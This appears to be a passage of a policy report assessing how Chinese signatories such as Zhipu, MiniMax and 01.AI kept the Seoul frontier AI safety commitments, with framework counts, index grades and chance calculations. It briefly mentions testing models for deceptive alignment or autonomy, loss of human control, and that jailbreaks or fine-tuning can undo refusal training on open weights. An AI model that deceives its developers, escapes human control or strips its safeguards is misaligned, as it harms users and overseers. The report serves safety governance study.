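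CnAISDA is also much weaker than the British or American institutes, which are government agencies. Its Chinese name means "network" rather than "association". In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025). An official from China's main economic planning agency confirmed at the July session that CnAISDA had government support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes that support mainly to a wish to take part in global discussions, and sees a potential tension with the government's priority of promoting innovation.

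The first five commitments stayed the same. In commitment VI, companies now promise to strengthen their assessment of how people might misuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent its potential misuse in high-risk scenarios. Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same session that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, which supports their reading. But the text doesn't name these risks, and Concordia AI points out that it doesn't define the frontier risks it refers to.

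The July revision also dropped, and did not replace, the companies' December promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and in AI that operates robots. That promise was the closest the pledge came to addressing the loss of human control, one of the two severe risks that ministers had named in Seoul. The companies' promises on severe risk therefore became somewhat clearer on misuse but weaker on control.

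In a new commitment VII, on international cooperation, companies promise to join global dialogues on AI safety and to share their experience of identifying and reducing risks. The drafters also seem to have had a foreign audience in mind in the English preamble, which says that self-discipline helps to gain "the trust of the international community", while the Chinese version refers only to the trust of society (社会信任).

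Five companies joined the original seventeen around this time: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecom equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is known mainly for building large language models, so they added little to the pledge's coverage of frontier AI.

AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round, which seems to conflict with other counts. Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original seventeen on a new website run by CAICT and the alliance, and CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026. By these counts, no company had left. The disagreement may come from treating two documents as one. CAICT's 22 companies signed the pledge under its December 2024 title, whereas the July text names CnAISDA's members as its initiators and has no list of companies. DeepSeek most likely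 remains a signatory of the original pledge, but it is unclear whether it endorsed the revision.

### Disclosure without verification

CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety tests. In July 2025, eighteen companies disclosed 43 practices, which CAICT and the alliance published on their website. The practices include team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. If all eighteen companies were among the 22 signatories, four signatories had not disclosed any practices.

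Concordia AI found the published summaries brief and "relatively generic", with little detail about individual companies. The examples in CAICT's 2026 report suggest what Chinese companies consider good practice. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risks. iFlytek audits the code of its training platform for weaknesses such as unauthorised access, and Tencent has built a tool that scans for vulnerabilities in 30 kinds of AI components. These measures are useful but mostly protect AI systems from attackers. On tests for deception or hidden dangerous capabilities, CAICT cites work by foreign organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research but gives no example from a Chinese company.

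Nobody appears to have checked whether the disclosures were true. CAICT lists testing and third-party cooperation as ways industry could in future make sure that companies' disclosures are accurate and their measures effective. CAICT already tests models, so it would be an obvious candidate to do this, but it is not independent. It wrote the pledge, collected the disclosures, and thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for supporting its 2026 report.

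Even an accurate disclosure may reveal little about a company's influence over its models. CAICT reports that large companies usually place AI safety in one business department, which struggles to coordinate research, legal and IT teams across the group. Such a company can truthfully disclose that it has a safety team and a designated leader, as commitment I requires, even if neither can delay a release.

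Some companies may also be doing more than they disclose. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack capability, but it did not publish the evaluations. These are severe risks of the kind the Seoul commitments address. Under the AIIA text, DeepSeek promised to disclose its safety measures "proactively", which does not clearly oblige it to publish what the tests found.

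## February 2025: the deadline and who met it, country by country

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened and the safety frameworks fell due, the British government added two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, and two American ones, NVIDIA and Magic, to its list of Seoul signatories. According to MLex (2025), MiniMax has backing from Alibaba and Tencent and develops multimodal models and chatbots that play characters. 01.AI specialises in open-source language models, and its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, is a former Google and Microsoft executive. NVIDIA mainly designs chips used to train and run AI models. Magic, a Californian start-up, automates programming and research in the hope of reaching artificial general intelligence.

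The note on the British government's page for the commitments mentions only "additional organisations", not when the four companies agreed or who approached them. The technology ministry did not respond to MLex's questions. The page shows no later additions, so the list has stayed at twenty.

Zhipu had almost nine months to write a framework before the February deadline, whereas MiniMax and 01.AI had three days, unless they had agreed well before their names appeared. The Seoul text has no exception for late joiners, but it would be harsh to say that these two missed the deadline in the same sense as Zhipu. A fairer test is whether they published a framework in the following year, and neither did.

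### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

By September 2024 only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had published a framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Magic's policy dates from July 2024, seven months before the company joined the Seoul list. The bibliography of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also dates the framework of Naver, a South Korean technology company, to 2024. Seven more companies published theirs in early 2025. This clustering around the Paris summit is good evidence that the deadline had some effect, at least on companies that were willing to publish.

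An early 2025 version of METR's list had eleven frameworks, and it placed NVIDIA among seven companies with nothing. NVIDIA's document had appeared by the time METR finished its March 2025 survey, which brought the total to twelve. The survey also checked each framework for nine elements:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
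- conditions for halting development
- tests that bring out a model's full capabilities
- a schedule for testing
- accountability
- a procedure for updating the policy

The table shows where the twenty signatories stood in March 2025. The last column adds up the elements that METR found in each framework.

| Headquarters | Signatory | Signed | Published by March 2025 | Elements (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
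| United States | Anthropic | May 2024 | Framework (September 2023) | 9 |
| United States | OpenAI | May 2024 | Framework (December 2023) | 9 |
| United States | Google | May 2024 | Framework (May 2024) | 9 |
| United States | Microsoft | May 2024 | Framework (2025) | 9 |
| United States | Meta | May 2024 | Framework (2025) | 8 |
| United States | Amazon | May 2024 | Framework (2025) | 8 |
| United States | xAI | May 2024 | Draft framework (2025) | 5 |
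| United States | IBM | May 2024 | Summary of existing practices | – |
| United States | Inflection AI | May 2024 | Nothing | – |
| United States | Magic | February 2025 | Framework (July 2024) | 7 |
| United States | NVIDIA | February 2025 | Framework (2025) | 3 |
| South Korea | Naver | May 2024 | Framework (2024) | 5 |
| South Korea | Samsung | May 2024 | Framework for on-device AI only | – |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | May 2024 | Framework (2025) | 9 |
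| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | Nothing | – |
| Canada | Cohere | May 2024 | Framework (2025) | 3 |
| France | Mistral AI | May 2024 | Nothing | – |
| China | Zhipu | May 2024 | Nothing | – |
| China | MiniMax | February 2025 | Nothing | – |
| China | 01.AI | February 2025 | Nothing | – |

Nine of the 11 companies headquartered in the United States had a framework, as did one of the two in South Korea, one of the two in the United Arab Emirates and the only Canadian company. The French company and the three Chinese companies had none. METR described IBM's and Samsung's documents as similar responses to the Seoul commitments but did not count them as safety frameworks for severe risks.

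METR's list still had the same twelve companies in December 2025. Zhang and colleagues reported in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, that eight of the twenty signatories had still not published, including all three Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades leading AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which also found no published framework from Zhipu or Mistral as of 3 June 2026.

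The Chinese companies have disclosed some safety information in other forms, which a count of frameworks does not capture.

### Frameworks of very different quality

In a count of frameworks, G42's document, which had all nine of METR's elements, counts the same as NVIDIA's and Cohere's, which had three each. The count also includes drafts, such as xAI's. The version of that draft that METR cited is dated 20 February 2025, ten days after the deadline, and describes thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk. xAI completed the framework on 20 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

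The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, applied a stricter standard nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. By METR's count, six of the sixteen had no framework. If all six are among the ten, the other four had published something but still fell short. The Midas Project gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F. It also said that risk thresholds were vague even at OpenAI and Microsoft.

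Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. More seriously, the wording was often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its commitments. The study comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit whose founder, Siméon Campos, co-authored it. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, says SaferAI co-wrote the framework of G42, one of the twelve companies. This is a reason for caution about G42's score, but it hardly affects the general finding.

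In March 2025, only six of the twenty signatories had a framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and G42. No signatory from China, South Korea, Canada or France had one. This standard is somewhat stricter than the Seoul text, which also allows other kinds of thresholds.

The 2026 index grades companies whether or not they have a framework. A panel of seven experts assessed nine companies from public evidence and a survey. For safety frameworks, Zhipu got a D-, slightly below xAI's D and above Mistral's F. Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments, also got a D-. So signing made no visible difference to Zhipu's grade, and the institute attributes Zhipu's rating largely to the Chinese regulatory environment.

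The institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", since one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed overall. But the top four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, were all American, and no Chinese company scored above a D-. The reviewers also found that these four had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. A company can stay on METR's list while it revises its promises. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, from September 2023 through version 3.4.

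### Could the Chinese result be chance?

None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework, compared with 12 of the other 17. To see how surprising that is, suppose that nationality made no difference, and that the eight companies without a framework were a random draw from the twenty. One Chinese company would have an 8 in 20 chance of being among the eight. If it was, another would have a 7 in 19 chance, and the remaining one a 6 in 18 chance. The probability that all three are there is therefore

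(8 × 7 × 6) / (20 × 19 × 18) = 336 / 6,840, or about 4.9%.

METR's earlier list had nine companies without a framework, so the same calculation gives (9 × 8 × 7) / (20 × 19 × 18), or about 7.4%.

This is suggestive, but the calculation gives only the chance of such a pattern if nationality were irrelevant. The probability that nationality mattered also depends on how plausible the other explanations are, so the calculation doesn't show that it is 95%. The result also changes a great deal with the choice of comparison.

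| Comparison | Companies that did not meet the standard | Chinese companies, all among them | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories, IBM and Samsung counted as publishers | 6 of 20 | 3 | 1.8% |
| All signatories, METR's count in March 2025 | 8 of 20 | 3 | 4.9% |
| Signatories outside the United States | 6 of 9 | 3 | 23.8% |
| All signatories, thresholds and both halting conditions required | 14 of 20 | 3 | 31.9% |
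| The original sixteen signatories | 6 of 16 | 1 | 37.5% |

The row for signatories outside the United States is probably the most informative. Nine of the 11 American companies published, compared with three of the nine others. If publication were assigned at random among the signatories, a gap at least that large in the Americans' favour would occur about 4% of the time. This gap is therefore about as hard to attribute to chance as the one between Chinese and other companies. Only half of the non-Chinese signatories outside the United States published, so within that group it is much less unusual that none of the three Chinese companies did.

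None of the three Chinese companies published a framework, the most extreme result that three companies can produce. A different decision at one company would have removed most of the apparent national difference. If Zhipu alone among them had published a framework, seven companies would have been left without one, and the probability of at least two of the three Chinese companies being among those seven by chance would have been 27%.

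### Size, age and late joining

The Chinese signatories differ from the typical signatory that published in several ways. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA are among the largest companies in the world, while Zhipu still had little revenue in 2024. A small or young company has fewer people to write policies and run dangerous-capability tests, and it may doubt that its models count as frontier AI. Two of the three Chinese companies also joined late. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of nationality from these other factors. The best one can do is compare them with similar companies elsewhere.

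Magic and NVIDIA joined on the same day as MiniMax and 01.AI. Magic already had a framework, so its record doesn't show what a company can do in three days. NVIDIA is the better comparison. It had no framework on METR's early 2025 list but published one by March, so joining late may excuse a delay of weeks, but it cannot excuse the sixteen months that MiniMax and 01.AI had let pass by June 2026. NVIDIA has far more resources than either company, but its document had only three of METR's nine elements. The Chinese companies could have met that standard with a fairly short document, so lack of staff is not a convincing explanation for publishing nothing.

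Mistral and Inflection, which are not Chinese and signed in May 2024, didn't publish frameworks either. Mistral is the only French signatory, and France hosted the summit at which the frameworks were due. The Future of Life Institute writes that Mistral's leadership consistently downplays frontier risk. Both companies had as much time as Zhipu, so signing late and factors specific to China can't explain every missed deadline.

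Among the Emirati signatories, G42 published a framework but the Technology Innovation Institute did not, and among the Korean signatories, Naver published one but Samsung did not. The home country therefore doesn't explain the difference within either pair. SaferAI's help is one likely factor in G42's case.

China has no such pair among the signatories. Neither Alibaba nor Tencent signed. If one of them had signed and published a framework, that would have suggested that company size explains the missing frameworks, while a failure to publish would have suggested a cause specific to China. The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published framework in 2026, which makes five Chinese developers without one. This somewhat strengthens the case for a common cause in China. The institute criticises Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek for deferring to regulation on the most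 extreme risks, and a company that looks to the state for its safety rules may see little point in publishing its own. But Alibaba and DeepSeek never promised an international audience that they would publish a framework, so their lack of one is not evidence about how Chinese companies treat such promises.

### The White House commitments

Companies can also be compared on an earlier American pledge that no Chinese company signed. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models with red teams, sharing information about risks, securing model weights and reporting publicly on what the models can do. Almost all of the sixteen companies are American. If they kept their promises about equally well, the gap in the Seoul results would look more like a difference between countries.

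Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has an outside red team or limits access to model weights to relevant staff. A company's score is the percentage of indicators that its own public documents up to 31 December 2024 showed it met. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

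The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The top six companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which each scored at least 66%. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. The members averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Most of the companies share a home government, so nationality cannot be the main reason for this gap of almost 34 points.

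The scoring has weaknesses, but they don't seem large enough to explain the gap. Companies get no points for measures they don't disclose, so the scores reflect both conduct and openness. Membership in the Forum was the main way to earn the indicator for sharing information about risks, but that indicator is worth only 3.3 points. Other scoring choices favoured weaker companies, many of which met all four watermarking indicators simply because they made no models for sound or images.

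It is harder to tell why members do better. They are also large or well-funded developers at the frontier, and careful companies may be more likely to join such an association. Members also signed early. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. But the July group consists of the six members and Inflection, which scored only 36.7%. Inflection's score suggests that early signing does not explain the members' higher scores, but one company is too little evidence to be sure.

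The same division appears in the Seoul results. All six Forum members published a framework, but only 6 of the other 14 signatories did. If the twelve publishers were drawn at random from the twenty signatories, all six members would be among them about 2.4% of the time. All three Chinese companies would be left out 4.9% of the time, so by this measure publication is more strongly associated with Forum membership than with nationality. When the six members are excluded, the probability that chance alone would leave out all three Chinese companies rises to about 15%.

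Nationality may still matter partly through Forum membership. All six members were American, and the Forum publishes technical reports partly meant to help companies fulfil voluntary commitments. A Chinese company outside the Forum would have less help and probably feel less peer pressure, however seriously it took the risks. But Naver, G42 and Cohere published frameworks without being members, so Zhipu could presumably have done so too.

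## 2025 and 2026: what Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI disclosed

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework by June 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. Zhipu confirmed that spring, in a Future of Life Institute survey, that it had not published one. Both sources predate the second half of 2026, so any of the three companies may have published a framework since then.

Zhipu has disclosed its safety work in technical reports, stock exchange filings and answers to outsiders' questions, and the institute calls it more transparent than its Chinese peers. But it has said much more about how it handles everyday product safety and emergencies than about when a model would be too dangerous to release.

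### Zhipu's answers to the survey

The Future of Life Institute sends companies about 35 questions for its AI Safety Index and publishes the answers in full. Zhipu answered for both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while Alibaba and DeepSeek answered for neither. Zhipu's 2026 answers are far more specific than its chief executive's two sentences at the time of the Seoul summit.

When asked about its safety framework, Zhipu chose the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute wrote the word "yet", so the answer is not evidence that Zhipu was preparing a framework.

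In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that Zhipu had said it was developing a plan for existential risk, meaning the risk that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. In the 2026 survey, Zhipu said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence controllable, safe and beneficial. If this is the same plan, Zhipu finished it within about six months. Zhipu said it had not published the plan because the field was developing rapidly and much about the solutions was still uncertain.

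That is a weak reason for secrecy, because Seoul signatories may revise what they publish, as Anthropic has done repeatedly. But Anthropic also told the institute that its plan for this question was internal, although it linked to a related compliance document. Zhipu, unlike Anthropic, has no published framework either.

Zhipu described one technical safety team, the Safety Center, which has more than ten full-time technical staff. Asked in the survey to distinguish immediate product safety from research on future dangers, Zhipu listed only product safety work: preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), building classifiers that detect unsafe content, and controlling safety online. Such a team can make a chatbot harder to misuse, but it would need other skills to find out whether the underlying model could help a novice make a pathogen.

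Its emergency arrangements are more impressive on paper. Zhipu claimed all five elements on the institute's list:

- it can return to an earlier version of a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours, and has tested this in the past year
- it can quickly tighten safeguards or switch off particular capabilities, and has tested this too
- it has held a live emergency drill in the past year
- it has a written plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
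- it has a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about specific risks, such as biological or cyber risks

Nobody has independently confirmed these claims, and the institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it. The first two measures work only on services that Zhipu runs itself. Zhipu publishes the weights of many GLM models and cannot roll back copies that people have already downloaded.

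Two other answers are probably Zhipu's, though the published survey doesn't make clear which company gave them. One concerns a test in which a developer deliberately trains its model to excel at a dangerous task. The test is especially relevant to open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can do the same training. OpenAI told the institute that it had skipped the test for GPT-5.5, whose weights it does not release, but had run it on its open-weight models for biological and cyber capabilities. Zhipu apparently ran it for deceptive alignment or autonomy, meaning that a model hides its real aims or acts without human direction, and did not select biology, chemistry or cyberattacks.

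According to the second answer, Zhipu has a written policy to notify a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its unacceptable-risk threshold, even if it will not release the model. OpenAI said that it had no such policy. If Zhipu gave this answer itself, it has a stronger rule than OpenAI on this one point and must have some internal idea of unacceptable risk. Outsiders don't know the threshold, so they cannot judge whether a model is ever likely to reach it.

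### A chief executive's signature

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, went further in public than the head of any other company in the index by signing a Future of Life Institute statement in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, has also acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks.

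A chief executive who asks governments to ban the industry's most ambitious goal takes some risk with investors and officials, so the statement shouldn't be dismissed as public relations for a foreign audience. However, it asks for a ban that would bind everyone and doesn't commit Zhipu to stop alone, which commitment IV would require if Zhipu could not contain a model's risks. A company could sincerely support the ban while expecting to keep building until governments agree on one. Zhipu's own threshold would be better evidence of what it would do in the meantime.

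### What Zhipu published about GLM-5

Zhipu's technical report on GLM-5, the model that the Future of Life Institute assessed in summer 2026, contains little about severe risks. The institute found no details of any evaluation for biological or chemical danger. Zhipu told the institute that the released version of the model was the one that went through its final round of safety tests. This rules out the common problem of a developer modifying a model between testing and release, but the public doesn't know which dangers the tests covered.

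The report does include one result relevant to a severe risk. GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark that measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The benchmark has 1,507 tasks, so if Zhipu ran all of them, the model succeeded on about 650. Anthropic used CyberGym to assess the cyber risk of Claude Opus 4.7. Zhipu presented its score as a measure of the model's capability, and the institute did not count it as risk assessment.

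With a little more text, Zhipu could have made the score useful under the Seoul commitments by naming a score above which it would investigate further, explaining why it chose that number, and describing the safeguards it would then add. Without these details, a higher score on the next model will look like progress no matter how dangerous the capability becomes.

### Zhipu's record against the eight commitments

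The table compares what each commitment requires with what Zhipu had disclosed by June 2026, according to the two editions of the index. It leaves out the two answers that may belong to another company.

| Commitment | What Zhipu disclosed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Safety tests on the released version of GLM-5; a cyber benchmark score | Which severe risks it tested for, and the results |
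| II. Set thresholds | Nothing | Thresholds, reasons and examples |
| III. Mitigate | Jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and online controls | How safeguards depend on a model's capabilities |
| IV. Halt if necessary | A tested ability to withdraw or restrict a deployed model | A process for deciding not to develop or deploy one |
| V. Keep investing | A safety team with more than ten technical staff | How it will prepare for more capable models |
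| VI. Assign responsibility | A named incident commander and a duty roster | A governance structure and a whistleblower policy |
| VII. Report publicly | A technical report and survey answers | An account of how it implements the first six commitments |
| VIII. Explain outsiders' role | Permission for outside evaluators to publish results without censorship | How outsiders help to assess its thresholds and compliance |

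Zhipu has disclosed the least about commitments II and IV, which would require it to decide in advance when to stop. The domestic AIIA commitments ask for safety teams and an incident procedure, which Zhipu says it has, but not for severe-risk thresholds or a promise to halt. Its public record therefore fits the domestic pledge better than the international one. Zhipu may put more effort into promises that matter to Chinese officials, or safety teams and incident procedures may be easier to set up than thresholds.

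### How the index grades companies

The summer 2026 index uses 37 indicators in six domains. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research, news reports and the survey. The seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains closest to their expertise. They graded against fixed descriptions of good and bad practice rather than ranking the companies, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0, a D is worth 1.0, and anything below 0.7 is an F.

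The panel included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Yi Zeng, the Chinese researcher who had asked in Seoul for interoperable thresholds. The institute also gave the panel a summary of Chinese regulation so that reviewers would not judge Chinese companies only by Western disclosure practices.

| Domain | Zhipu 2025 | Zhipu 2026 | Alibaba 2025 | Alibaba 2026 | DeepSeek 2025 | DeepSeek 2026 |
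|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F | D | F | D | F |
| Current harms | D | C- | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | D+ | D- | D | F |
| Information sharing | C- | D | D+ | D | C- | D- |
| Overall | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |

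Zhipu came fifth in both editions, but its score fell by 0.24 points. Its largest drop was in risk assessment, from D+ to F. In winter the Future of Life Institute had praised Zhipu for sharing more about its risk assessment and for allowing outside evaluators to publish their findings uncensored. The F most likely reflects the lack of published severe-risk tests for GLM-5, since the domain covers tests of each company's current flagship model.

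The fall doesn't necessarily mean that Zhipu's practices got worse. Two of the eight winter panelists had left, one new expert had joined, and the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Alibaba and DeepSeek also scored lower. But Anthropic and OpenAI stayed within 0.03 points of their winter scores and Meta improved, so reviewers had not become harsher towards everyone. The companies that had disclosed little about their newest models mostly scored lower.

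The index also has a bias that should have helped Zhipu. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern engagement with the institute itself, through answering its survey and endorsing its statement on superintelligence. Zhipu answered the survey and its chief executive endorsed the statement, but the company still got only a D for information sharing. It had not published a detailed specification of how its model should behave or the standing instructions it gives its chatbot.

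### Sanctions and a stock market listing

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, weeks before the safety frameworks were due. Suppliers need a licence to send goods or technology covered by American export controls to a listed company. According to the Future of Life Institute, American officials allege that Zhipu supports China's military, which the company denies.

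The designation may have made Zhipu less willing to publish tests for dangerous capabilities. If Zhipu reported that a GLM model was good at cyberattacks, American officials could cite the result as further evidence against the company, a risk OpenAI doesn't face. This is a guess, and it explains only part of the silence. Zhipu had about eight months to write a framework before the designation, and it could have published thresholds and a procedure for halting without any test results. It also kept answering a foreign organisation's questions about its safety practices after the designation, so it evidently remained in contact with outsiders.

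Zhipu and MiniMax both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. A listing forces a company to disclose a great deal, but the prospectus is meant to tell investors what could reduce the value of their shares, such as lawsuits, export controls and new regulations. A company can describe all of these risks without naming the capability at which it would withhold a model. Zhipu evidently didn't regard its listing documents as a safety framework, because it told the institute months later that it had not published one.

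A listing could even discourage a company from making firm promises. Investors may object to a commitment to withhold a valuable product, and a listed company has to be careful about making public promises it might not keep. But Zhipu and MiniMax could also use their annual reports to explain each year how they carry out the Seoul commitments. Commitment VII calls for public reporting but doesn't prescribe a format, so a few pages in an annual report would be enough if they covered the right subjects.

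### MiniMax

MiniMax's lack of a framework is the clearest fact about its record on severe risks. The institute doesn't grade the company, so there are no survey answers like Zhipu's. Zhang and colleagues published their count about five months after the listing and placed MiniMax among the signatories without a framework, which suggests they did not find one in its listing documents either.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists MiniMax among its members and contributors. A committee of the Chinese-backed organisation published the report in November, and Yi Zeng led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The list covers everyone from invited experts to people who only sent comments, and it doesn't give MiniMax's role. It also includes Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Baidu and 360, none of which signed the Seoul commitments.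 Joining such a group shows some interest in frontier risks, but it doesn't replace the company's own thresholds.

### Does the pledge still apply to 01.AI?

01.AI hadn't published a framework by June 2026 either. The Seoul commitments cover only models and systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, though, and it is unclear whether 01.AI still trains models of that kind. The institute leaves 01.AI out of an index that is mainly for companies with the most capable models, but this is weak evidence that it has stopped, because the index leaves out MiniMax too.

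If 01.AI has stopped training frontier models, most of the pledge does not apply to it for now, because it would have no new model to test before and during training and no development to halt. But the commitments also cover the deployment of systems. If 01.AI built a product on another company's frontier model and gave it new tools or access to sensitive data, it could create risks that the original developer had not tested for, and it should assess the product before release.

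The Seoul text has no procedure for a company that stops developing frontier AI. The British government still lists 01.AI as a signatory, and the company could return to training large models without telling anyone. 01.AI could resolve most of this with a short public statement that it does not currently develop or deploy frontier AI, and a promise to publish thresholds before it does so again. This would take almost no work for a company that had really stopped, so a shortage of staff would not be a good reason to stay silent.

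### Does signing predict disclosure?

Alibaba and DeepSeek also build advanced models in China but did not sign the Seoul commitments. If signing had made companies more open, one would expect Zhipu to have disclosed noticeably more than either.

The overall grades give little support for this, as with the grades for safety frameworks. Zhipu's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba in summer 2026 is too small to mean anything. If five experts graded a domain and one changed a D to a D+, the company's overall score would rise by 0.3 / (5 × 6) = 0.01. DeepSeek's 0.47 was much lower, but Mistral, which did sign, scored only 0.33. The Future of Life Institute also made the same main criticisms of all three Chinese companies, including the lack of a public whistleblower policy.

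The grades combine disclosure with other things, such as how models perform on safety benchmarks, so they may hide real differences in what the companies disclosed. Zhipu was the only one of the three to answer the survey, and it did so twice. The institute praised Alibaba, but not Zhipu, for being more open than its peers about testing its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers or users want.

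Even a larger gap would not prove that the pledge caused it. Zhipu was the only Chinese company willing to sign in May 2024, and it may already have been more open to foreign scrutiny, which would lead it both to sign and to answer surveys. A better test would compare Zhipu's disclosures before and after the pledge, but Zhipu was still a small start-up when it signed, and companies often publish more as they grow.

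Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. A Chinese signatory that publishes no results is therefore like most of its domestic competitors, except that most of them never promised an international audience that they would report publicly on their risk management.

### Private reports to regulators

A reasonable defence of the Chinese signatories is that they may report to their government instead of the public. Chinese law already requires something similar. Zhang and colleagues explain that companies must register their models and pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI that can influence opinion. Regulators may therefore know much more about GLM models than foreign readers do. Zhipu's claim to have a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies is consistent with this.

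Private testing for severe risks seems to happen in China. DeepSeek reportedly ran tests that it did not disclose, and an outside count of published results would miss such tests. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its own method has this weakness, since it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they have other ways to deal with regulators.

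The Seoul text allows some of this. Commitment VII lets a company withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details from the public, which it may share with its home government instead. Lark, the invented company, could rightly keep its red team's method secret, because the method would help people get around the model's safeguards. It could give the method to its government and still publish its 20-point threshold, the trial's result and its decision not to release Lark-4.

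The exception therefore justifies withholding sensitive details much more than it justifies withholding a whole framework. Twelve signatories had published frameworks by March 2025, so a company can describe its thresholds and procedures in general terms without giving away dangerous knowledge. A private report to Beijing could make Zhipu's models safer, but it would not fulfil the company's separate promise to publish its framework.

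It is also unclear whether the private reports cover severe risks. The mandatory assessment before release covers areas such as socialist values, discrimination, individual rights and reliability. According to the institute, as of June 2026 no binding national rule in China explicitly addressed frontier risks or defined how companies should assess them. A company could therefore pass the assessment without testing whether its model helps with biological weapons. Regulators may ask for more in private, and CAICT has tested whether code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba can help with attacks. But there is no public evidence that Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI has given the government a threshold at which the company would stop.

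## 2026: capable open-weight models and the promise not to deploy

Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time. Two months later Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which was so much better at attacking software that the company held back its weights for two weeks. Zhipu had never published a threshold, so outsiders could not check either release against the company's own limit.

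### Why open weights make commitment IV harder to keep

Under commitment IV, a company continues to deploy a model only if the remaining risk stays below its threshold. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct mistakes after release by watching for misuse, banning users, improving its filters or withdrawing the model. A company that publishes the weights gives up all of these options permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute. The only remaining safeguard is refusal training, which users can often undo.

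The remaining risk of an open-weight model is therefore close to its risk with no safeguards, as with Lark-4. A developer that takes commitment IV seriously would have to test the model without safeguards and keep the weights private if the result exceeded the threshold.

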